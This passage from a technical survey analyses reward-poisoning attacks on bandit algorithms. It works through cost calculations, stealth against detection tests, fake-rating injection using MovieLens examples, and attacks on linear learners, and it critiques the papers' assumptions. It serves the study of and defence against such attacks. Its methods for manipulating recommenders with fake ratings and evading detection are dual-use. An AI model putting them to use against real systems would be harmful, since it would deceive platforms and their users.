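That is possible because UCB has two weaknesses. It estimates each arm's value by averaging its rewards equally, however implausible they are, so after two pulls a single reward has half the weight in the estimate. And the bonus that should correct such mistakes grows extremely slowly. A neglected arm's bonus doubles only when t rises to its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. ε-greedy also relies on averages, but its random exploration doesn't depend on them, so corrupting early rewards can't stop it from trying an arm.

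### A single step in numbers

Take two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.4, the second being the target, with σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and Δ₀ = 0.1. UCB has pulled each arm once, and suppose every reward equals its arm's mean. In round 3 the two bonuses are equal, so the learner pulls the better arm. The attacker calculates:

1. β(1) = √(0.02 · ln(2π²/0.15)) ≈ 0.312.
2. The highest acceptable average for the better arm is 0.4 − 2 × 0.312 − 0.1 ≈ −0.325.
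3. Over two pulls, that allows a total of −0.65.
4. Without interference, the total would be 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.
5. The change is α_t = 1.8 + 0.65 = 2.45.

The learner receives a reward of 0.9 − 2.45 = −1.55. If later rewards also equal their means, it doesn't return to the better arm until about round 130,000. For comparison, the oracle attack with a margin of 0.1 changes rewards by a total of about 36 in the first 5,000 rounds.

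But the attack cost doesn't stay low. Most of the initial shortfall came from the 2β(N_g) allowance, which has almost vanished by round 130,000 because the target has so many pulls, leaving only Δ₀ = 0.1. UCB now pulls the better arm about 90 times in quick succession before the bonus falls below this margin, and the total attack cost jumps from 2.45 to about 56. With Δ₀ = 0.23, the first change would have been only slightly larger, at 2.71, and would have lasted for more than 10 million rounds. A simulation that stops at 100,000 rounds would show only a slightly lower attack cost for Δ₀ = 0.1, the worse setting.

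The reward of −1.55 is a more basic problem, because it is impossible if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The most the attacker can then do in round 3 is replace 0.9 with 0, which leaves the better arm's average at 0.45, still above the target's 0.4. No number of further zeros can bring that average down to the required −0.325, and the required average rises above 0 only once the learner has pulled the target nine times. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that they put no limit on the changes, and that bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis. Researchers have since used their attack to test robust versions of Thompson sampling. Tests that use clicks or ratings have to limit the changes so that no reward falls below the minimum, and the theorems about the number of pulls and the total size of the changes don't apply to this limited attack.

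### The least an attacker can spend

An attacker who doesn't know T can in fact do about as well as one who does. The solution is in Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, whose final version appeared in 2024. Instead of a fixed Δ₀, the attacker uses a margin that grows exponentially with the arm's number of pulls:

μ̂_i ≤ μ̂_g − 2β(N_g) − 3σ·exp(N_i)

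UCB's bonus is at most 3σ√(log t), so the learner stops returning to arm i once exp(N_i) reaches √(log t). This takes ½ log log t pulls, rounded up, which is 2 pulls for a million rounds and 3 for 10¹⁰⁰ rounds. The attacker's total change to the rewards is of order Kσ√(log T) plus the sum of the D_i, up to log log T factors. In the two-armed example, the attacker would subtract 1.94 from the reward on the better arm's first pull, and UCB would not return to that arm for about ten billion rounds.

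The same idea works on Thompson sampling. In Zuo's version, the learner draws a value for each arm from a normal distribution with mean μ̂_i and variance 1/N_i. The attacker has to allow for a lucky draw instead of a bonus, and enforces

μ̂_i ≤ μ̂_g − 2β(N_g) − 4·exp(N_i) − √(8 log(π²K/(3δ)))

The total change to the rewards again grows like √(log T), but σ doesn't multiply that term, because the spread of the draws doesn't depend on the reward noise. The attack therefore needs a larger total change against Thompson sampling than against UCB when the noise is very low, and a smaller one when the noise is high. Zuo ran both attacks for a million rounds on two arms and compared them with Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB. The table gives the total change to the rewards for the smallest and largest gaps.

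| Noise σ | Gap | Jun and colleagues, on UCB | Zuo, on UCB | Zuo, on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 114.4 | 14.5 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 360.3 | 16.8 | 20.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the newer attack's advantage. At σ = 0.1, the older attack's costs correspond to about 118 pulls of the better arm with Δ₀ = σ, a setting meant for attackers who don't know T. If the attacker knew that the run would last a million rounds and chose Δ₀ = 0.17, the formula of Jun and colleagues would give a cost of about 5.6 for the gap of 2, close to Zuo's 3.6. So most of the reduction comes from a margin large enough to keep the learner away from the better arm until the end. Zuo's attack also removes the need to guess that margin beforehand.

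Zuo also proves that no attacker can do much better. For two arms with a gap of Δ and T large enough:

- UCB pulls the better arm more than T/26 times, with probability 0.9, if the attack cost is below Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1.
- Thompson sampling pulls it more than T/10 times, with probability 0.81, if the cost is at most Δ + 0.1√(log T).
- ε-greedy, exploring each arm with probability c/t, pulls it more than T/4 times, with probability 0.8, if the cost is at most cΔ·log(T)/6.

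By this measure, ε-greedy is the hardest of the three to attack, and the original attack by Jun and colleagues already has the best possible growth rate for it. The bounds describe how the total change to the rewards grows with T, not how much a particular run requires. With σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5, the bound for UCB is negative, and therefore uninformative, until T exceeds roughly 10²²⁴. The bounds also assume that rewards have no lower limit. When rewards must lie between 0 and 1, an attack on UCB needs a total change of order log T.

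### Avoiding detection

The interval test from *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* would immediately detect a poisoned reward of −1.55 from an arm that has just returned 0.9. In the example, the better arm's interval runs from 0.59 to 1.21 after its first pull and from −0.58 to −0.07 after its second. The learner raises an alarm in round 3 because these intervals don't overlap.

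The paper then designs an attack that the test almost never detects. Suppose the learner pulls arm 1 first, and arm 1 isn't the target. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. It leaves the first reward from arm 1, r₁, unchanged.
2. When the learner first pulls any other non-target arm, the attacker subtracts enough to put that arm well below r₁. It then subtracts exactly the same amount from all the arm's later rewards. These rewards look like ordinary draws from a worse arm, so their averages give the test nothing to find.
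3. On later pulls of arm 1, it lowers the arm's average to r₁ − β(1) − β(N₁), which is as far as the test allows.

Arm 1 is the difficult one because its first reward is already on record. Its average can drop below r₁ − β(1) at first, but β(N₁) shrinks with every pull, so the average has to rise back towards r₁ − β(1) if the learner keeps pulling the arm. If the target's mean is above this level, the attack succeeds against UCB and ε-greedy with high probability, with a total change to the rewards of order log T. If the mean is below it, an attacker who stays undetected will almost certainly fail. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β(1) is about 0.31, so a first reward of 0.9 protects the learner against a target with a mean of 0.4. The attacker can push the average down to about 0.34 on the arm's second pull, but has to let it rise towards 0.59 as the pulls accumulate. A first reward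 of 0.6 gives no such protection, because the attacker can keep the average below 0.3. In the protected case, the paper's bound allows at most about 16 pulls of the target per unit of total change, or a number of order log T if that is larger, so promoting the target in nearly every round would require a total change of order T.

This protection depends on the attacker not knowing how large the gaps could be, since a constant attack with a large enough constant escapes the test. According to the paper, no constant is always large enough because true means can be arbitrarily far apart. That holds for normally distributed rewards with unknown means, but many applications have a known range.

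The test is nearly useless for clicks. With σ = 1/2, the usual value for rewards between 0 and 1, β(1) for two arms is about 1.56, which is larger than the whole range of rewards. The test would therefore not flag an arm that returned 1 on its first pull and 0 on every later pull, or an arm whose rewards the attacker had all set to 0.

The paper's simulations used 10 or 30 arms with σ = 0.1 and ran for 10,000 or 20,000 rounds. With high probability, the test detected the attack of Jun and colleagues early enough that the target arm received few pulls, but the stealthy attack went undetected to the end. The paper stops counting target pulls at the alarm, so the simulations measure only detection. It leaves open what the learner should do next, including how to recover the better arm's true average. The paper also constructs a low-regret learner with a selection rule designed to be vulnerable.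 A stealthy attack almost always succeeds on this learner, so adding the test doesn't guarantee protection.

### Fake records with valid rewards

The attacker in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* can only add fake records with valid rewards. It can't overwrite real rewards, but it has one advantage over attackers who can, because a fake user can rate any item, including ones the learner hasn't just recommended.

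An attacker limited to valid ratings can't drag down an average with one extreme reward and has to add many low ones. Bringing an arm with 300 pulls from an average of 0.9 down to 0.3 takes 600 fake zeros. But the effect lasts much longer, because the fake records count as pulls and an arm with many pulls has a small bonus. The paper proves that if an arm's average is at least 2β(N_g) + 3σδ₀ below the target's, where δ₀ is a number the attacker chooses, then with probability at least 1 − δ UCB won't return to the arm before round exp(N_i·δ₀²).

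The attacker waits until UCB has pulled a non-target arm log(T)/δ₀² times, which makes exp(N_i·δ₀²) equal to T, and then injects enough of the lowest valid ratings to push the arm's average below the threshold. A sudden flood of one-star reviews might attract attention, so a slower variant sends small batches, spaced so that each one keeps the learner from pulling the arm until the next arrives. Both variants need on the order of log T fake records.

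The paper tested them on ten films from the MovieLens ratings data, with σ = 0.5, δ₀ = 0.2 and the least popular film as the target. Over a million rounds, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time under either variant. Nearly all of the other 0.32% of rounds were in the waiting period, which takes 346 pulls of each of the nine other films. When the attacker injected the same number of fake records at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time.

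The attack needs a gap between the target's average rating and the lowest valid rating. The main theorem assumes that the lowest rating is at least 3β(1) + 3σδ₀ below the target's mean. With σ = 0.5, β(1) alone is more than 1.5, so no film with ratings of 0 or 1 could meet this condition. The paper also gives a weaker condition, which has to hold only when the attacker injects the records. It uses 2β(N_g), which shrinks as the learner pulls the target. With the MovieLens test's settings, the target's average must still exceed 0.3 + 2β(N_g), or no number of zeros will push the other films far enough below it.

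### Changing logged rewards

Some learners don't update after every round. A news site might collect clicks all day and update its bandit algorithm at night, which gives an attacker the chance to alter the whole day's log at once. For this case Liu and Shroff, in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, Σα_t², subject to the learner pulling the target in the next round with probability at least 1 − δ. The condition depends on the learner:

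- For ε-greedy, the target's poisoned average must be at least ξ above every other arm's, where ξ is a small margin.
- For UCB, the target's average plus bonus must be at least ξ above every other arm's.
- For Thompson sampling with normal distributions, the exact probability is hard to handle. Liu and Shroff use a stricter condition instead, in which the probabilities that each other arm's draw beats the target's must add up to at most δ.

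The first two are quadratic programs with linear constraints, and the third has a convex constraint set, so standard software solves all three quickly.

In 1,000 trials, each learner first ran for 1,000 rounds on five arms with σ = 0.1. The target arm had a mean of 0, and Liu and Shroff drew the other means at random between 0 and 1. They measured effort as the ratio of √(Σα_t²) to the square root of the sum of the squared clean rewards. Every attack succeeded, and this ratio was below 10% for ε-greedy, below 2% for UCB and below 5% for Thompson sampling.

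These low ratios are a poor measure of how conspicuous the changes are. To move an arm's average by d, the squared changes to its rewards must sum to at least d² times the number of its logged rewards. The smallest attack therefore moves arms with few rewards the most, and a poor target has few. If the log holds 990 rewards from the best arm and 5 from the target, the solution for ε-greedy raises the target's average 198 times as far as it lowers the best arm's. The target's few rewards may change drastically while the ratio stays small, because the ratio divides by the size of the whole log. UCB probably has the lowest ratio because it gives a rarely pulled arm a large bonus, so the target needs only a small increase to overtake the others.

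The figure for Thompson sampling depends on an unusual version of the algorithm, which divides each arm's average reward by σ² but keeps the usual standard deviation of σ/√N for the draws. With σ = 0.1, differences between arms count a hundred times as much as in standard Gaussian Thompson sampling. To control the standard version, an attacker would have to create a wider gap between the arms' averages, and so alter the rewards more.

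The optimisation also covers only the next pull. The effect of raising the target wears off as the learner receives genuine rewards, and Liu and Shroff didn't test how quickly.

### Fake praise before launch

Companies often train a bandit algorithm on historical data before launch, which is called a "warm start". In October 2026 Zeng and colleagues asked how many fake records in that data it would take to make the learner choose the target in every round after launch, when all rewards are genuine and the attacker has lost access. Each fake reward must lie between r_min and r_min + R, the lowest and highest valid values.

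Suppression works when the target's mean is well above r_min. The attacker gives every competitor enough minimum ratings to lower its average and shrink its bonus, which takes on the order of K log T records. But if the target is a film that hardly anyone likes, its mean is already close to r_min. Bad ratings can't push a competitor's average below r_min, so even a heavily suppressed competitor ends up level with the target or only slightly below it. The attacker then has to shrink the competitor's bonus until it is smaller than this difference, which takes a very large number of records.

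Fake praise for the target creates a larger difference. To keep the target's average ρ above the floor for all T rounds, the attacker has to offset up to T genuine low rewards, which takes about Tρ/R top ratings. The bonus of each competitor must then stay below ρ, and 3σ√(log T/n) < ρ requires n ≈ 9σ² log T/ρ² records. With K − 1 competitors, the total is about

Tρ/R + 9σ²(K − 1) log T/ρ²

A higher ρ increases the number of fake records needed for the target and reduces the number needed for its competitors. The total is lowest at ρ = (18Rσ²(K − 1) log T/T)^(1/3), where the target receives exactly twice as many fake records as the competitors combined. This minimum is of order T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3). Zeng and colleagues prove that when the target's mean is close enough to the floor, no attack on UCB can use fewer fake records to leading order, and that any attack that comes close to this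 minimum must place about two-thirds of its records on the target.

Their MovieLens test targeted the film *Glitter*, which only 11 of 669 raters had given four stars or more. With ten films, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the formulas give a rough estimate of more than a million fake records for suppression alone, which is more than the number of rounds the attacker wants to control. The combined attack takes about 124,000, of which about 82,000 give *Glitter* a high rating. One record in eight is still fake, so "sublinear" shouldn't be taken to mean small.

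In the experiments, UCB chose the target in every round after launch. Zeng and colleagues compared this with an attacker who stays active after launch and sets every non-target reward to 0. Against this second attacker, UCB was still choosing other films nearly half the time at a million rounds, and the attacker had to falsify the reward each time.

Raising the target requires less manipulation here than adding a fixed amount to every target reward, because the attacker needs to raise it only by ρ, which shrinks as T grows. The best split also depends on the learner. It is again two to one for Thompson sampling, whose draws become less spread out as records accumulate, just as UCB's bonus shrinks. For ε-greedy, Zeng and colleagues' attack divides the records equally, because the learner keeps exploring at random however many fake records there are.

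The analysis assumes that the learner treats every record in its log as genuine and that the log has only a few genuine records per arm, five in the MovieLens test. A long genuine history would make the averages harder to move, but it would also shrink the competitors' bonuses, which the attacker otherwise has to do with fake records. Zeng and colleagues do not determine which effect is stronger.

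## Attacks on linear and contextual learners

A linear learner with a shared θ estimates it from the rewards of every arm, so a falsified reward on one arm also shifts the estimated values of the others, even those the learner has never pulled. This sharing also limits the attacker, because genuine rewards from one arm can contradict false rewards from another.

### One changed reward shifts every estimate

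Let θ̂⁰ be the estimate that LinUCB would reach from the same pulls if all rewards were clean. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* shows that the estimate from poisoned rewards is

θ̂ = θ̂⁰ − A⁻¹(α_1 x_{I_1} + … + α_{t−1} x_{I_{t−1}})

where A is the matrix from LinUCB's bonus, built from the features of all past pulls. The bonus itself depends only on features, so the attacker can influence it only by changing which arms the learner pulls.

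Suppose LinUCB has pulled an arm with features (1, 0) nine times and no other arm. The matrix A is then diag(10, 1). If the attacker subtracts 1 from one of the nine rewards, the first coordinate of θ̂ falls by 0.1. The predicted reward falls by 0.1 for the pulled arm and by 0.06 for an arm with features (0.6, 0.8), but rises by 0.06 for an arm with features (−0.6, 0.8). On a news site, erasing a click on a football article would also lower the predicted rewards of other sports articles.

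Pooling also makes false estimates harder to maintain. Plain UCB is slow to correct a falsely low average, but a linear learner gets evidence about an arm whenever it pulls others with similar features. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that, for a least-squares fit to feature vectors of length at most 1, an attacker with budget C can shift θ̂ by at most C/λ. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of xxᵀ over past pulls, which measures how much data the learner has in the direction it has explored least. For a fixed budget, this bound shrinks like 1/t if the features vary enough for λ to grow in proportion to t, but λ stays small if the learner keeps pulling one arm, and a false estimate can then last.

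### Replacing rewards with noise

In many contextual bandits, the arms don't share a single θ. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which each visitor has a feature vector x_t and each article has its own parameter θ_i, so the mean reward is θ_iᵀx_t. A falsified reward for one article then affects only that article's estimate, as in an ordinary bandit.

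Their attack leaves the target's rewards alone and replaces all others with noise:

r_t = r_t^0 if I_t = g, and r_t = η_t if I_t ≠ g

where η_t is random noise with a mean of 0 that the attacker generates. In terms of the change to the reward, α_t = r_t^0 − η_t for non-target arms. The attacker needs to know which arm the learner pulled and how noisy genuine rewards are, but not the parameters or the learner's algorithm. The attack can also promote a set of target arms instead of just one.

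Like the oracle attack, this attack exploits low regret. Garcelon and colleagues assume that every arm has a mean reward above 0 and at most 1 for every visitor, so giving the other arms a mean of 0 puts them below the target. The argument for the oracle attack then applies, with the target's lowest mean reward over all visitors in place of the margin ε. They conclude that, with high probability, any learner with sublinear regret pulls the target T − o(T) times and the attack cost is o(T). For LinUCB with separate parameters, their bound on non-target pulls is of order (log T)².

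Garcelon and colleagues consider the attack hard to detect where low rewards are normal, as in advertising, because the false rewards come from a fixed distribution with ordinary-looking noise. But if rewards can't be negative, as with clicks, the attacker can only replace every non-target reward with 0, because noise with a mean of 0 is sometimes negative unless it is always 0.

Garcelon and colleagues also adapt Liu and Shroff's ACE attack to this setting. The adapted attack computes a confidence interval for each arm's mean from the clean rewards. It then subtracts enough from the reward to bring the pulled arm's upper limit below a fraction of the target's lower limit, but never more than 1. They give no general guarantee for this attack because its false rewards drift as the intervals shrink, which is also the problem with the proof for ACE. They do prove a guarantee for LinUCB with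 separate parameters, using a slightly different version that doesn't cap the subtraction. This version changes the rewards by a total of order log T and doesn't need them to be bounded.

In simulations the version without the guarantee did slightly better. Garcelon and colleagues attacked LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling, ε-greedy and Exp4, a relative of Exp3 that chooses among the recommendations of several experts. They generated 40 random problems and ran each for a million rounds. On these synthetic problems, every learner pulled the target more than 97.8% of the time on average when the attacker used noise, and more than 99.4% under the adapted ACE attack. On film ratings from MovieLens and joke ratings from Jester, the averages were above 94% for both attacks. The lowest single result was about 77%, for linear Thompson sampling under the noise attack.

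### Pushing rewards down when arms share θ

Bogunovic and colleagues test learners with a shared θ, where mean rewards lie between −1 and 1. A target may then have a negative mean, and giving every other arm a mean of 0 would make the target look worse than the rest. So they changed the attack. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, their attacker subtracts

α_t = θᵀx_{I_t} + 1

which lowers the mean to −1, the smallest possible value. Their attacker knows θ and can therefore leave the genuine noise in place instead of generating its own.

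Garcelon and colleagues' guarantee does not hold when all arms share one θ. It requires the poisoned rewards to form a problem that fits the learner's model, and usually no single θ predicts a reward of −1 for 49 different arms and the true value for a fiftieth. In one of Bogunovic and colleagues' experiments, the learner had 50 arms with five features each, scattered evenly around zero. If a learner without a constant term in its model received a reward of −1 from arms on all sides, its best fit would be a θ̂ near zero, which favours no arm. The attack's effect then depends on which arms the learner pulls while the budget lasts.

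The oracle attack has the same difficulty. In a linear problem its formula is

α_t = max(θᵀx_{I_t} − θᵀx_g + ε, 0) for I_t ≠ g

and the attacker again needs to know θ. The poisoned means follow the true linear function for poor arms and are flat at θᵀx_g − ε for all arms better than that. The attacker leaves the poor arms alone, so they keep supplying genuine evidence about the direction in which rewards increase, and this evidence favours the arms that the attacker is trying to suppress. With separate averages, that evidence would have no effect on the better arms.

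When features change from round to round, promoting "the first arm" may mean promoting something different each time. A linear learner predicts rewards from features and doesn't use arm numbers, so Bogunovic and colleagues' "simple θ-based attack" chooses its target by features. The attacker picks a false parameter θ′, in their experiments a random vector of length 1, and in each round targets the arm with the largest θ′ᵀx. The attacker leaves that arm's reward alone and lowers the mean reward of any other arm to −1. If the features never change, this is the same as their version of Garcelon and colleagues' attack with that arm as the target. They expected the θ-based attack to work better when features vary a lot. The attacker has to see the features of all available arms, and the rewards still don't follow θ′, since most of them are −1.

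### Flipping the parameter

The flip-θ attack replaces the mean reward θᵀx with −θᵀx. The change is

α_t = 2θᵀx_{I_t}

which is negative when the true mean is negative, so that bad arms look good. All the poisoned rewards fit a single linear model with parameter −θ. Every pull therefore supports the same false conclusion, and the learner's ability to generalise from one arm to another works for the attacker. The best arm looks worst and the worst looks best.

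The flip-θ attack requires a lot of corruption because it changes the rewards of every arm. Flipping a mean reward of 0.9 to −0.9 uses 1.8 of the budget, so a budget of C = 150 lasts for about 83 such pulls. Once the learner has settled on an arm with a true mean of −0.9, the attacker has to add 1.8 on every pull to keep it there. Without a budget limit, the total corruption would therefore grow on the order of T, whereas the oracle attack needs less corruption as an ordinary bandit learner settles on the target. Bogunovic and colleagues call flip-θ highly aggressive for this reason.

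Their experiment used 50 arms, a budget of 150 and 40,000 rounds. Their description of the features implies that a typical arm's mean is about 0.26 above or below zero, and that the best arm's is a little under 0.6. By a rough calculation, the budget is enough to corrupt about 360 pulls if the learner spreads them evenly, or about 130 if it always pulls the best arm or the worst. Either way, more than 99% of the rewards are clean, so the attack can do lasting damage only if the false estimate keeps the learner away from informative arms after the budget runs out. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) uses the same flip but fixes in advance how many rounds it lasts.

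### Making an elimination algorithm discard good arms

Some learners work in phases and permanently discard arms. Bogunovic and colleagues' robust learner, Robust Phased Elimination, pulls a selection of the remaining arms many times in each phase, estimates θ from that phase's rewards alone, and drops every arm whose predicted reward is too far below the best. To test it they designed the Top-N attack. Whenever the learner pulls one of the N best remaining arms, the attacker subtracts

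α_t = θᵀx_{I_t} + 1

and leaves all other rewards unchanged. They used N = 3 and N = 5. The attacker needs to know θ, to rank the arms, and also which arms the learner still has.

The attack exploits the fact that an elimination algorithm never returns to an eliminated arm, whereas UCB may return to an arm after a long wait. The attacker therefore needs to cause only one elimination per arm. When one good arm is gone, the next best takes its place in the top N. However, the estimate starts afresh in every phase, so the attacker has to change enough rewards within a single phase to pass the elimination threshold.

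Attacking several arms at once makes sense when the arms share θ. The best arms usually have similar features, so if the attacker falsifies the rewards of only one, the genuine rewards of the others raise its estimate again. A larger N leaves fewer of these genuine rewards but uses the budget faster, since each attacked pull of an arm with a mean of 0.9 uses 1.9 of it.

### The same name for different attacks

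Papers often call these attacks "Garcelon", after the first author, or simply "oracle", but these names don't specify the exact procedure. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* uses Garcelon's name for an attack that replaces rewards with noise. This is close to the original, but the attacker acts only when the learner pulls one of the better half of the arms. The paper's oracle attack has the same restriction and measures its margin from the worst arm.

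To compare the attacks, suppose the learner pulls an arm with a mean of 0.9, the target arm (if the attack has one) has a mean of 0.4, and the worst arm has a mean of 0.1. The table shows what each attack does on that pull and how many such pulls a budget of 150 would cover, ignoring noise. Both oracle attacks use a margin of 0.01, as in the papers.

| Name | Version | Pulls attacked | Poisoned mean | Cost | Pulls with C = 150 |
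|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcelon | Garcelon and colleagues | all non-target arms | 0 | 0.9 | 167 |
| Garcelon | Bogunovic and colleagues | all non-target arms | −1 | 1.9 | 79 |
| Garcelon | *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* | better half of the arms | 0 | 0.9 | 167 |
| Oracle | Bogunovic and colleagues | non-target arms above 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 294 |
| Oracle | *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* | better half of the arms | 0.09 | 0.81 | 185 |
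| Flip-θ | Bogunovic and colleagues | all arms | −0.9 | 1.8 | 83 |
| Top-N | Bogunovic and colleagues | N best remaining arms | −1 | 1.9 | 79 |

A pull with a reward of −1 shifts θ̂ further than one with a reward of 0.39, so more pulls don't necessarily do more damage. With a shared θ, the estimate depends on the sum of each reward change times its features, so the same total change to one arm's rewards eventually has the same effect whether the attacker makes it in one round or ten.

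Restricting an attack to the better half of the arms can also reduce the damage. Suppose an ordinary bandit has twenty arms with means of 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1.00. If the attacker suppresses every arm except the worst, a deceived learner loses 0.95 per round. If the attacker suppresses only the better ten, the learner moves to the arm with a mean of 0.50 and loses 0.50 per round.

*Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* used an attack budget of 100 for a million rounds. Most mean rewards in its synthetic data lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the budget is enough to attack roughly 180 pulls when the attacker replaces rewards with noise, and about 500 to 650 under the oracle attack. The noise has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01, so it is negative half the time, which conflicts with the paper's rule that poisoned rewards must stay between 0 and 1.

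*Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* tests linear learners under "Garcelon's attack" and an "oracle MAB attack", with five arms and a budget of 200. Its account of the experiment gives no formula for either attack, and a reader can't tell from the names whether the attacker pushed rewards to 0, to −1 or to just below a target. It credits both attacks to Garcelon and colleagues, although the oracle attack comes from Jun and colleagues.

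Newer papers sometimes avoid the names. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) instead gives the value that its attacker aims for, which can't be learned from a name alone. In one experiment, the attacker can alter the rewards of five out of ten arms and tries to lower their expected rewards to −4 with a budget of 200. If a vulnerable arm had a mean of 0.9, each attack would use 4.9 of the budget, which would last for about 40 pulls. In a second experiment, with a nonlinear reward function, the attacker lowers the means of two out of four arms to only −0.1. From the same starting mean, each attack would use 1, and a budget of 200 would last for 200 pulls.

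### Targets that can't be promoted cheaply

In an ordinary bandit without a floor on rewards, an attacker can promote any arm by lowering the rewards of all the others. In a linear problem, some arms can't look best whatever the attacker does. Suppose three arms each have a single feature, with values −0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. If θ̂ is positive, the third arm has the highest predicted reward, and if θ̂ is negative, the first does. No value of θ̂ puts the middle arm on top. LinUCB's bonus doesn't help, because it is smallest for the middle arm. With more features, the same limit applies to any target arm whose feature vector is an average of other arms' vectors.

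Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, give a subtler example. The true parameter is θ = (1, 1), and there are three arms:

- the target, with features (0, 1) and a mean of 1
- the best arm, with features (1, 2) and a mean of 3
- a third arm, with features (−1, 2) and a mean of 1.

Suppose the attack succeeds at sublinear cost. Then the learner pulls the target in nearly every round, and nearly all of those rewards are genuine. It therefore estimates the second coordinate of θ correctly, and its estimate of θ approaches (a, 1) for some number a. The predicted rewards of the other two arms are 2 + a and 2 − a. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, which exceeds the target's predicted reward of 1.

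If the third arm didn't exist, the attacker could make the learner estimate the parameter as θ̃ = (−2, 1). The best arm would then appear to have a mean of 0, while the target would keep its true mean of 1. The attacker would lower the reward by 3 on each pull of the best arm and leave the target's rewards unchanged.

With the third arm present, the oracle attack fails completely against LinUCB. The target's feature vector is a quarter of the sum of the other two, so its predicted reward is a quarter of the sum of theirs, and its bonus is at most a quarter of the sum of their bonuses. LinUCB's score for the target is therefore at most half the larger of the other two scores, and LinUCB never pulls the target as long as either of those scores is positive. With a margin of 0.1, the attacker lowers the rewards of both other arms to 0.9, which keeps their scores positive apart from noise. The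 learner alternates between them indefinitely, and the attacker must reduce the reward by 2.1 on every pull of one and by 0.1 on every pull of the other.

The attacker can still promote this target, but only by changing the rewards much more. The target's predicted reward can exceed the other two only if all three are negative. So the attacker must lower the target's mean reward from 1 to below 0 on every pull, for a total change of more than T.

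An attacker who only wants to cause damage can still harm the learner in this example by promoting the third arm instead, whose true mean is also 1. Under the false parameter (−1, 0), the third arm keeps its mean of 1, while the best arm appears to have a mean of −1 and the original target a mean of 0. The attacker does not need to change the rewards from the third arm, and the learner loses 2 in nearly every round. Whether a linear problem resists attack therefore depends on the chosen target, and testing one target may reveal little about the others.

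### The general condition

Wang, Xu and Wang turn the example into a test for any linear bandit with a fixed set of arms. The attacker looks for a false parameter θ̃ that makes the target best by the largest possible margin ε without changing the target's own mean:

maximise ε
subject to θ̃ᵀx_g ≥ ε + θ̃ᵀx_i for every other arm i,
θ̃ᵀx_g = θᵀx_g,
and ‖θ̃‖ ≤ 1

This is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. The equality keeps the attack's cost sublinear, because the attacker need not alter rewards on the T − o(T) pulls of the target. If the largest ε is positive, the attacker can promote the target at sublinear cost against any learner with sublinear regret. If it is zero or negative, at least one such learner resists every attack of sublinear cost, and Wang, Xu and Wang prove that LinUCB does so without special protection. In the three-armed example, the largest ε is −1, which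 the attacker achieves by making both other arms seem to have a mean of 2.

The limit on the length of θ̃ keeps the false rewards on the same scale as genuine ones, much as a floor does. Wang, Xu and Wang say that an ordinary bandit, in which each arm has its own feature, always passes the test. They argue this by lowering the other arms' means by a "large enough" constant, which the limit doesn't always allow. With two arms and a target whose mean is −0.8, the other arm's mean would have to fall below −0.8 too, which would make θ̃ longer than 1. The claim holds if the target's mean is positive or if the attacker can ignore the limit.

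For the proof that a positive ε is enough, Wang, Xu and Wang construct an attack that generates every non-target reward from θ̃. Apart from noise, the change is

α_t = (θ − θ̃)ᵀx_{I_t} for I_t ≠ g, and α_t = 0 for I_t = g

The oracle null space attack gets its name because it changes θ only in directions that don't affect the target. It avoids the weakness of the linear oracle attack because all rewards, including the target's genuine ones, fit a single linear model. The learner's regret bound for that model therefore limits the number of non-target pulls.

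The attacker doesn't need to know all of θ for this. The optimisation problem uses θ only through the target's mean, and the attacker can replace the other rewards entirely. Wang, Xu and Wang therefore also propose a two-stage attack for an attacker who doesn't know θ:

1. The attacker checks whether any parameter of length at most 1 makes the target best. If none does, it gives up.
2. For the first T₁ rounds it generates all rewards from such a parameter, so that the learner mostly pulls the target. The attacker records the target's genuine rewards and estimates its mean.
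3. It solves the optimisation problem with that estimate and stops if ε isn't positive.
4. For the remaining rounds it generates non-target rewards from the new θ̃ and leaves the target's rewards alone, except for one correction.

The correction makes up for the false target rewards of the first T₁ rounds, and against LinUCB the attacker delivers it all at once. Suppose the learner pulled the target 100 times in those rounds, with a false mean of 0.9 and a true mean of 0.4. The attacker must then return a single reward of about −50 to cancel the difference, which any check for impossible rewards would catch. Wang, Xu and Wang acknowledge that a learner could notice the change between the two stages, and leave attacks on such a learner to future work.

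Against LinUCB, the best T₁ is of order √T, and the attack cost is then of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Against Robust Phased Elimination, the cost rises to order T^(4/5), which exceeds the budgets its guarantee covers. Wang, Xu and Wang tested both attacks on both learners with 30 arms, ten features and 10,000 rounds. In each case, the number of target pulls grew linearly and the attack cost grew sublinearly, though the cost grew almost linearly during the first stage of the two-stage attack. They redrew the random features and parameters until the target passed the test, so the results cover only vulnerable problems and don't measure how common they are.

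### Learners whose actions have later consequences

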